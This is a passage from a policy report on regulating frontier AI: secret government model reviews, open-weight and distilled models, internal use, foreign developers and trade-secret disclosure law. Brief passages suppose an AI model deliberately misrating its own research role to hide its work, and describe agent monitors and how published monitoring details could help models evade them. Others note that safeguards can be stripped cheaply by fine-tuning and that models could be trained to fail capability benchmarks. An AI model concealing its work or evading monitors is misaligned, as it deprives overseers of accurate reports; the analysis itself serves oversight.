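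The agreement among these critics is notable because they differ on how much regulation AI needs. But their evidence is mostly two cases from one month, and OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. Tillipman notes that companies that take part could help write the terms, and that accepting a voluntary review gives them a good argument against a compulsory one. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects that the president can make such decisions in secret, without Congress or the courts.

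Tillipman thinks most of the pressure will come from government purchasing. An agency might begin by giving bidders credit, say 5 points out of 100, for taking part in the review. A company that took part would then beat an otherwise equal rival that didn't. The agency can later make participation a condition of bidding. Something similar happened with FedRAMP, the federal security check for cloud services. It started as guidance from the White House budget office, soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and ended up in a statute.

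The pressure can also reach developers that have no government contracts. A contractor that builds software on someone else's model may have to promise that the model meets federal terms, and will then demand the same promise from the developer. The Department of Energy already requires contractors to pass on a clause about "unbiased AI principles" to subcontractors at every tier.

Tillipman wrote in June, before the framework existed, and she gives no example of a contract that rewards taking part. But after a contract dispute earlier in 2026, developers saw the government designate one supplier, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology. Tillipman reports that a court had temporarily blocked both measures by June, but the administration was still fighting for the designation in August, according to the Center for American Progress.

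The order also has officials help choose which partners get a covered model early. A software company among them can repair its products before attackers have the model, and can learn to use it before its competitors do. Yet in May the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as quoted in Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026). The order also tells the federal cybersecurity agency to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer might therefore gain customers because its model has been marked as dangerous.

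Conner imagines the administration giving one political party a new model before an election and withholding it from the other. Nobody has reported this, and security is a good reason to give a power company a new model before a games studio gets it. But as long as the rules for choosing partners are secret, outsiders can't tell a security decision from a favour.

### What secrecy protects

Tillipman, who opposes the current arrangement, agrees that the test questions should stay secret. A published cyber benchmark would reveal attack methods and threat scenarios that criminals could use. A company that wanted to avoid designation could also train its model to fail the benchmark's tasks and leave its hacking ability otherwise intact.

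Hiding the threshold makes it harder for developers to aim just below it, but this is a weaker reason for secrecy, because the large developers best able to exploit the threshold can also work out roughly where it is. Suppose a company has its own hacking test, whose results track the NSA's fairly well. If officials tell it that a model scoring 60 on this test is not covered and one scoring 75 is, it knows that the threshold lies somewhere between. After a few more models it will have a good estimate, while a newcomer will have none.

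Secrecy also makes the review less likely to find the right models. A company that doesn't know the criteria may not realise it should ask about its model. Semafor reports that people in the industry expect companies outside the briefings to stay away for this reason. The NSA can assess a model without an invitation, as Tillipman points out, but only if it knows the model exists and can get access to it.

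Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published. ARI also wants it published, and wrote in a post quoted by Nolan, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but objected to its lack of clear criteria for covered models.

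The order also gives developers little protection against a slow or mistaken decision. It caps the government's access at 30 days but sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered, or for approving partners. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". Under Section 5(c), the order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. Tillipman adds that a company could challenge the visible terms of a government contract, but perhaps not the classified benchmark behind them.

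Under SB 53, a watchdog group could compare OpenAI's conduct with its published framework and accuse it of a violation. Nobody outside the federal process can check whether a company skipped the review or whether officials treated two similar models differently.

### What officials could publish

The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process. It describes the framework simply as voluntary, and developers need to read the framework to decide whether to take part. The government has still withheld it, partly on national security grounds, saying that disclosing the records could cause "grave damage". That may be true of some passages, but it is hard to believe of every line in a document that officials showed to a group of companies.

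Much of the rest could be published at little cost:

| Information | Reason for secrecy | What could be public |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and scoring | Attackers could copy them, developers could train on them | The general skills tested and how often officials revise the test |
| Threshold | Developers could aim just below it | A description in words of what a covered model can do |
| Results for one model | They may point to flaws that nobody has fixed | Whether the model was covered, once it is released |
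| Trusted partners | The names come from companies' confidential customer lists | How officials choose partners, and how many come from each industry |
| Procedure | None that is obvious | Deadlines, the officials responsible and how to contest a decision |
| Counts and outcomes | A small total might identify a company | Yearly totals |

Describing the threshold in words would give attackers very little useful information, and developers already publish such descriptions in their safety frameworks. The government might say, for example, that it covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software. A small company could then at least judge whether to ask for an assessment.

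Publishing totals would reveal even less. The government could report how many models developers submitted, how many were covered, how long decisions took, and how often officials asked for a delay or a restricted release. If only three companies took part in a year, a reader might guess which one faced a delay, but OpenAI announced its own delay. In May, before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation disclosed that it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Tillipman recounts a June report in The Wall Street Journal that officials had told the center to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while they implemented the order. Even the index of withheld records included a count of 28 messages about trusted partners.

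Outsiders could tell from the number of models assessed whether the review was being used. To judge whether it was any good, they would also need to know how often officials found a serious problem and whether the developer fixed it before release. Officials could report this after the fix, without naming the flaw. Axios found that the framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, so the public may not hear about cases the review missed.

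Tillipman proposes that the center publish a common standard and accredit outside testers, while the NSA supplies secret details about threats in a restricted annex. This would keep the tasks secret but let companies, Congress and the courts see what a designation means. It would also give the center more work, and she acknowledges that Congress would have to provide resources and a legal basis. Conner suggests that in emergencies Congress might let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule him.

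Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would instead make the NSA's review compulsory and penalise companies that don't comply, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). That would end the argument over whether the review is voluntary. But if the threshold stayed classified, a company could be punished for not submitting a model it had no way of knowing was covered.

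## What about open, modified, unreleased and foreign models?

Frontier AI laws work best when one company trains a model, sells access to it from its own servers, and has an office that officials can contact. That company can answer questions about the model, change it or switch it off. Many important models don't fit this description. Some developers publish their models' weights, and others adapt a model that someone else trained. Some keep their best model unreleased for months, or work from a country where the regulator has no power.

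### Open-weight models

A company that hosts its own model can block a user, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. It loses these powers over any downloaded copy of an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) or by tricking it with prompts. The European Commission could order a developer to recall such a model, but the order would not remove copies already on other people's computers.

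The EU nevertheless gives some open models lighter treatment. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that their developers don't have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office or prepare information for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. The AI Act's preamble gives two reasons: open models help research and the economy, and publishing the weights and design already provides a lot of transparency. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data.

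To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The licence may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, if the restrictions are proportionate.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The developer of an open model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the same duties as the developer of a closed one, including a duty to keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as the model is in use. After publication, the developer can still assess risks by testing its own copy, but it can do little to reduce them, because it can't make anyone switch to a safer version.

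Checks before publication matter more for open models because the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are published. Users can remove the safeguards, so testers should remove them too and fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks to see what a determined user could make it do. The developer could also spend a few months offering the model only through its own servers, where it can still withdraw access. If the results are bad, the developer can keep the weights private or retrain the model without the most dangerous data. Even if it publishes the weights, hospitals and software makers can use the test results to learn what to prepare for.

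An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. A proposal published in Just Security would judge open models case by case. It objects to export controls because they would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. A duty to test would probably be easier to defend in American courts than a requirement to get a licence before publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

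Export controls could still be useful after a model is published, but only "at the right chokepoints", according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The weights themselves don't look like one of them. President Biden's administration briefly put the weights of powerful closed models on the export control list in 2025, but left out all open-weight models. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the rule also left out closed models weaker than the best open one, even if they took more than 10^26 operations to train. Each time somebody published a stronger open model, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones. The Commerce Department doesn't currently enforce the rule, Tech Policy Press reports.

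The R Street Institute argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials track goods by their serial numbers. AI chips have serial numbers, unlike downloaded files, so they are the most promising place to apply controls, although many models need far fewer chips to run than to train.

### Modified and distilled models

A company that adapts someone else's model knows what it changed, but often doesn't know how the original developer trained the model. It would be unreasonable to hold a small firm responsible for a whole model because the firm had fine-tuned it on a few thousand customer letters. But if companies that adapt models were never responsible, nobody might be responsible for a change that made a model much more dangerous.

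The European Commission normally treats a company that adapts a model as its "provider", the Act's term for the responsible company, if the adaptation uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold for that model is about 1.3 × 10^25. By the usual formula, training it on another 6 trillion tokens takes 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which would make the adapting company the provider. Training it on another 2 trillion tokens takes 0.49 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

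The limit becomes a third of the legal threshold if the adapter can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. That is 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. If Meta had kept its figures secret, the company that used 2 trillion tokens might have become a provider and come under the law.

A new provider usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change. It expects few companies to reach the limit today, but more to do so as they use more compute for modifications.

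A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". That is sensible for most of them, but compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 10 million tokens to remove its safeguards would take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/500,000 of the limit, and the computing would cost less than $20 at Heim and Koessler's prices.

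The Commission has some room to act, because the one-third rule is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing the safeguards might do that. But whoever removed them may be an anonymous user the Commission can't find. Regulators would do better to expect the original developer to plan for small modifications, since it can test for them before release.

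Distillation is harder to cover, because the student model can have entirely new weights. Under a clause in New York's original RAISE Act, a student of a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own computing cost more than $5 million, which at Heim and Koessler's prices buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. The act's duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, so the clause would have covered student models trained by a large company but not those trained by a start-up that had spent only $6 million. As Maldonado notes, the amendments of March 2026 removed the clause, and a student now counts only if it passes 10^26 operations itself.

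The clause had a weakness, because officials would have had to know which model was the teacher. An examiner could read the records a company leaves when it distils its own model, but a rival that collects a model's answers through ordinary accounts has good reason to hide it. Some Trump administration officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of this kind, according to Tech Policy Press.

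The EU may be able to regulate some distilled models without a special clause. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model's life, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model begins and ends. If a distilled model counts as part of the life of the model it was distilled from, the developer's duties for the original model also cover the distilled one. A distilled model with a large pretraining run of its own could instead count as a new model.

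### Unreleased models

The loss curve that Kaplan published for Anthropic in December 2026 included unreleased models. On the company's capability index, the model that staff were using in November led Fable 5.2, its best public model, by nearly three quarters of Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5. A regulator who tested only public models would have been well behind what Anthropic was using internally.

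A capability score also doesn't show what a company does with a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, so measuring it takes evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published some of that evidence in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

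IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its research work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then analyzed how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in them on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the research work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

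Anthropic's own model rated the tasks behind these figures. It could have biased the total by misjudging its own part in the work, or deliberately, to hide how much it did. An outside examiner could check by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks and comparing the results.

Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August and found that its live monitoring system had blocked about 0.002% of them, or more than 20,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and a person reads the 50 or so with the highest priority. A regulator would want to read some of the flagged transcripts that no one reads, because a low number of serious cases could mean either that the agents behave well or that the system ranks the transcripts badly.

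Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. METR has already made one such assessment. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

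All of this was voluntary. Existing law and ARI's proposal would give officials different amounts of information about the same model:

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which internal use counts | Use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU | Use of a frontier model that could pose a catastrophic risk | Any use of a covered model |
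| What officials get | Notice of the model, and documents on request | Summaries of the company's own risk assessments | Inspections, tests and quarterly filings on automated research |
| A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | Upper tier, if the internal use counts | Not covered | Standards don't apply, but the filings should include research that the model does |

The European Commission's guidelines treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market. If a developer used an unreleased model to screen every request to its public chatbot, the model would probably be covered. Coverage is less clear if the model only helps to design its successor. The developer could call that research, which the AI Act exempts before a model reaches the market, and the Commission could reply that the company's products depend on that work.

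The Commission may hear about a model even earlier because, under its guidelines, developers should estimate compute before the main pretraining run and notify the Commission if they expect to pass 10^25 operations. But a company that never planned to offer the model in Europe could argue that it does not have to do so.

ARI avoids these arguments by defining deployment to include internal use. A covered model would have to meet the same safety standards whether its users were customers or the company's own researchers. Developers would have to publish test results only for models they release, so the public would still learn little about unreleased ones. The blueprint's main weakness is its starting threshold of 10^26 operations. Going by what Kaplan wrote about Anthropic's training compute, that threshold would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026 until the regulator lowered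 it.

### Foreign developers

Chinese laboratories publish many of the best open-weight models. A regulator in Brussels or Sacramento can't send inspectors to Beijing, but it can set conditions for access to its market. The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based, and a foreign developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there.

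The exemption for open models weakens this rule for many Chinese laboratories. Suppose one publishes a model under a free licence and reports that it used 8 × 10^24 operations to train it. The laboratory needs no representative and owes the AI Office no technical documentation, so the Commission has nobody in Europe to ask whether the figure is true. If the true figure is 2 × 10^25, the laboratory should have had a representative and provided the documentation. The Commission can still count the model's parameters from the published weights, which gives it one of the two quantities in the usual compute formula, and it can test the model without permission. If the model is unusually capable, the Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk.

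The Commission can also turn to companies that use a foreign model. If a business sells a product in the EU with a foreign model built into it, the model counts as being on the EU market under the guidelines. The foreign developer is responsible unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU, in which case the business that built the product is responsible. That business may not know how the developer trained the model, so it has a good reason to choose a model whose developer cooperates.

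Developers that had a model on the European market before August 2, 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2, 2027, according to the timetable published by EUbusiness.

These conditions work best against a developer that wants European customers. A laboratory with no European revenue or property might ignore a fine. American state laws constrain it even less, because they exempt laboratories with less than $500 million in revenue, American or foreign, from most of their duties.

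Export controls mostly restrict what foreigners can get from American companies. Lawfare explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, and that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter. It sent Anthropic such a letter in June. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, Khawam writes, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department showed that it could quickly stop an American company from serving foreigners, but this power doesn't give officials any information about a Chinese model that Americans download.

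Discussion of such models has turned to the companies that host them. Lawfare reported in September on calls to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It also reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Just Security has published an argument that if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, the rest of the world would build on Chinese models instead.

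MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, wants the same mandatory safety testing for Chinese models as for all others, but somebody has to submit the Chinese models for testing. American cloud companies could be allowed to offer a model only after it had been tested, whoever made it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls that don't achieve their aims, also suggests paying more attention to firms that provide access to models. Any such rule would miss people who run a model on their own machines, though large-scale use takes a lot of chips.

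Cloud companies could also report on training. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. The provider could tell from its billing records that the customer had enough computing power to train a model above the European threshold, but not whether the customer had trained one or spent the month answering users' questions. If the customer split the work equally among three providers, each would see about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, and only an agency that received all three reports could add them up.

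The United States nearly required such reports. Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would also have made the companies verify foreign customers' identities. In September 2024 it proposed another that would have made American developers and owners of very large computing clusters report to it every quarter. Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if both had taken effect, they would not have required reports on a Chinese laboratory that trained its models on its own chips in China.

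## What may a developer keep secret, and from whom?

A developer usually has a much stronger objection to making information public than to showing it to officials. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026, its evaluators saw some evidence before Anthropic redacted it from the published version. They could weigh that evidence themselves, but everyone else had to rely on their judgement. A law can give a regulator the same kind of access without making the information public.

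### Who would gain from each secret?

A developer's claim to secrecy is stronger or weaker depending on who would use the information and for what. A rival might copy a training method, an attacker might exploit a security gap, and a member of the public might want to know whether a product is dangerous.

| Information | Who would gain from it | Claim against publication | Claim against a regulator |
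|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rivals and attackers, who could run the model at once | Very strong, unless the developer publishes them itself | Strong, because officials can test a model without keeping a copy |
| Training methods | Mainly rivals | Strong | Moderate, but weak where a method affects safety |
| Data sources | Rivals, copyright holders, people whose personal data is included | Strong for the exact mixture, weak for broad categories | Weak |
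| Training compute | Rivals, slightly; anyone checking whether a law covers the model | Moderate before release, weak after it | Very weak where coverage depends on the figure |
| Test results | Customers and the public; attackers choosing a model | Weak for overall results, strong for dangerous details | Very weak |
| Security measures | Mainly attackers | Strong for details, weak for the general standard | Moderate, because a leak could do real damage |
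| Incidents | Victims and other developers; attackers, until someone fixes the flaw | Strong before the fix, weak after it | Very weak |

The level of detail matters as much as the subject. A rival learns almost nothing from hearing that a company trains on public web pages, but a list of datasets with the share of each could save the rival months of experiments. Similarly, the public can learn that a model helps novices with a biological weapon without seeing the answers that helped them.

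The case for secrecy is clearest for model weights. American laboratories have traditionally kept them on their own servers and sold access to the models, as Vagle explains, so a thief who copied the weights would have the product itself.

Data sources are more contested. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a court brief in which researchers warn that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", the presence of test questions in the training data. A regulator that relies on a model's test scores therefore has good reason to ask about the data.

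Developers also have an unusual justification for keeping security details secret. If a company publishes exactly how it monitors its AI agents, later models may be trained on that description, including models that try to evade monitoring.

### What American law protects

Under federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has independent economic value because others don't know it and can't readily learn it by proper means. A company's model weights easily qualify. A compute figure that competitors can estimate from the number of chips may not, and one the company has published doesn't.

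The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Its Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner doesn't have to prove that release would cause it substantial competitive harm, as many courts had required. The exemption can therefore cover many safety test results as well as training methods.

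A separate law, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority. An offender loses their job and can go to prison for up to a year. The act covers an agency's official decisions to disclose as well as leaks. It does not apply to state officials, and Congress can authorise disclosures that the act would otherwise forbid.

### When does disclosure take property?

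The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) is the leading decision on whether disclosing a trade secret counts as such a taking. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress let the EPA use such data when assessing rivals' products, and release much of it to the public. Monsanto argued that both practices took its property.

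The Court first held that a trade secret can be property. Missouri law treated it as property, and an owner can sell it or put it in a trust. The right to exclude others is central to that property, so disclosure destroys the property even if the owner can still use the information.

The Court then asked whether Monsanto had a reasonable expectation, backed by its investment, that the EPA would keep the data confidential. The answer depended on the law at the time Monsanto submitted them:

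| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could disclosure take property? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for data that Monsanto designated as trade secrets and the EPA accepted as such | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | Only the limited protection in the new rules | No |

For the first period, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act. The Court replied that a law punishing unauthorised disclosure did not guarantee that Congress would never authorise disclosure. In the last period, Monsanto knew the rules when it chose to submit its data in return for the right to sell pesticides.

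Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the EPA from using or releasing the data, because the Court held that any taking served a public purpose and that the remedy was money. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the first period. She thought publishing the older data would take Monsanto's property, but wanted more facts about whether the company had expected the EPA to use the data internally.

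For AI, the decision favours laws that state their disclosure rules before companies hand anything over. It also makes it expensive for a government to withdraw a promise of secrecy. If California published confidential reports from 2026 under a law passed in 2030, developers could argue that they were in the same position as Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. A legislature that wants to make reports public after five years should say so at the start.

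Developers can argue that they differ from Monsanto because they don't need a licence to sell a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit, noting that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The tobacco companies already gave federal officials ingredient lists in confidence. A court might likewise accept a duty to tell a regulator about training methods but reject a duty to publish them.

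The 1978 pesticide rules let qualified requesters see health and safety data but generally protected manufacturing processes. They also kept the data from foreign and multinational pesticide companies unless the owner agreed. A similar division could work for AI, with a law that makes safety test results public and protects the training recipe. The trial judge in Monsanto's case thought the public could get enough assurance from the EPA's decision to register a product, but the Supreme Court left that judgement to Congress. The trial judge's argument would be weaker in California, where no official approves a model before its release.

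### What California and the EU keep confidential

California's SB 53 allows developers to redact material when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Nobody has to approve the redactions, and the law doesn't expressly entitle officials to see the full text, though the attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation.

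The RAISE Act, as New York legislators first passed it in 2025, set a clearer rule. Developers would have published redacted safety protocols and given officials the full text on request, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

California's redaction rule covers documents that a developer "publishes", so it may not cover the confidential summaries of risks from internal use that developers send to Cal OES. The law firm Goodwin reads the rule as letting developers redact those summaries too. On that reading, a company could hide trade secrets from officials whom the law already requires to protect them.

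An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish their assessments of internal use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the switch from publication to confidential summaries among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The final law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, along with critical incident reports and whistleblower reports.

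From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the critical incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Neither report may reveal trade secrets or weaken a company's security. The reports might contain very little, because few companies are covered and the definition of a critical incident is narrow. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI incident of 2026, fell below the threshold, so its first report might not mention it.

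In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the law to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary to assess risks and use their powers. They must have effective cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need them. The article makes an exception where EU trade-secret law permits disclosure, such as when someone reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

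Article 78 of the EU AI Act restricts what officials can do with a developer's secrets, but doesn't let the developer withhold them from officials. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers that sign the safety chapter also give the AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. Officials can therefore see more in Europe than in California, though the public may see less.

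### xAI's challenge to public disclosure

Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources or owners, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold.

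Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets, force it to speak and leave it unsure what to publish. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company as saying its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

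On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. To win on its property claim, xAI had to show that the law would make it disclose actual trade secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes xAI's argument as too abstract. The judge complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

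xAI has a better argument about timing. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, but California enacted it only in September 2024. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, says this could strengthen the claim, because companies may have built their datasets without knowing that they would have to describe them. But he also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have complied with very general summaries. If the attorney general accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that it must reveal anything valuable.

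The free-speech claim could matter more for other laws. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three standards that a court might apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must have a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive.
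- Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- Under the lenient test from a 1985 case called *Zauderer*, the state may require facts about a product if they are uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome to provide.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. California replies that the summaries are ordinary facts about a product, like those on a label. Bernal chose the middle standard, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. Someone choosing a model for medical work, for example, might want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data. Bernal found nothing in the law that tried to influence what models say. But he also saw "a distinct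 possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the state demands too much.

In *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the Knight First Amendment Institute defends the law on free-speech grounds, arguing that governments should have substantial freedom to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. This argument is persuasive for a list of data sources, but it applies less clearly to a law that makes a company assess how dangerous its product is.

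Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask companies for facts and not to make them adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked two state laws that it thought went too far. One required social media companies to report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children.

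AI regulators who keep developers' filings confidential may resolve objections about trade secrets but still face objections about speech. Under the children's law, companies had to give those assessments only to the state, which would have kept them confidential, and the court still applied strict scrutiny.

SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe how they already manage risk. This could help it in court, because the judges in the social media case suggested that a state could require companies to disclose existing policies. But SB 53 also makes large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve judgement. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' concern that a broad ruling for xAI could overturn other disclosure laws.

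The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. AB 2013 remains in force, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend it for xAI while the case continues. Even a ruling for California might not settle whether the law is constitutional.

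### How much do companies hold back?

The public summaries under AB 2013 reveal little. Popular AI reports that OpenAI describes the data for all its systems together, in broad groups such as public data, partner data, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and that collection began around 2018. xAI's summary also uses broad groups. Neither summary shows what went into a particular model, and a rival would learn almost nothing from them that it hadn't already assumed.

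Neither company needed to black out any text to do this. Under SB 53, too, a developer has to explain its redactions but not its vague wording. Counting redactions would therefore understate how much companies withhold. ZwillGen warns developers that redacting too much could make their disclosures less useful, but so could writing too generally.

xAI told the appeals court that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. The European Commission's template for public summaries already asks for more detail than OpenAI gave California. A large developer has to list the internet domains from which it scraped the most content, covering the top 10% by volume. Rivals could learn something from such a list, but they would still not know how the developer filtered the data or how much of each source it used. If companies can publish these lists in Europe without losing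 an advantage, California could reasonably ask for more than it gets now.

Safety frameworks were less secret than some objections to SB 53 implied. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* reported in November 2025 that companies were unsure how to protect trade secrets under the new law. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the outlet that the companies covered by the law were "basically already doing these things". A company that has described a safety test in a blog post can hardly claim that the test's existence is a trade secret.

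The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026 are a stronger test because they include unreleased models. Competitors could see from them roughly how fast each company was improving, information that a company might have called highly sensitive a few months earlier.

The companies still revealed much less than they could have. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so outsiders can't reproduce the figures, and neither company explained how it achieved its results. Kaplan gave an upper limit on the training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but not a total for each. These disclosures support keeping training methods secret, but they weaken the case for hiding how capable a model is or roughly how much compute it used.

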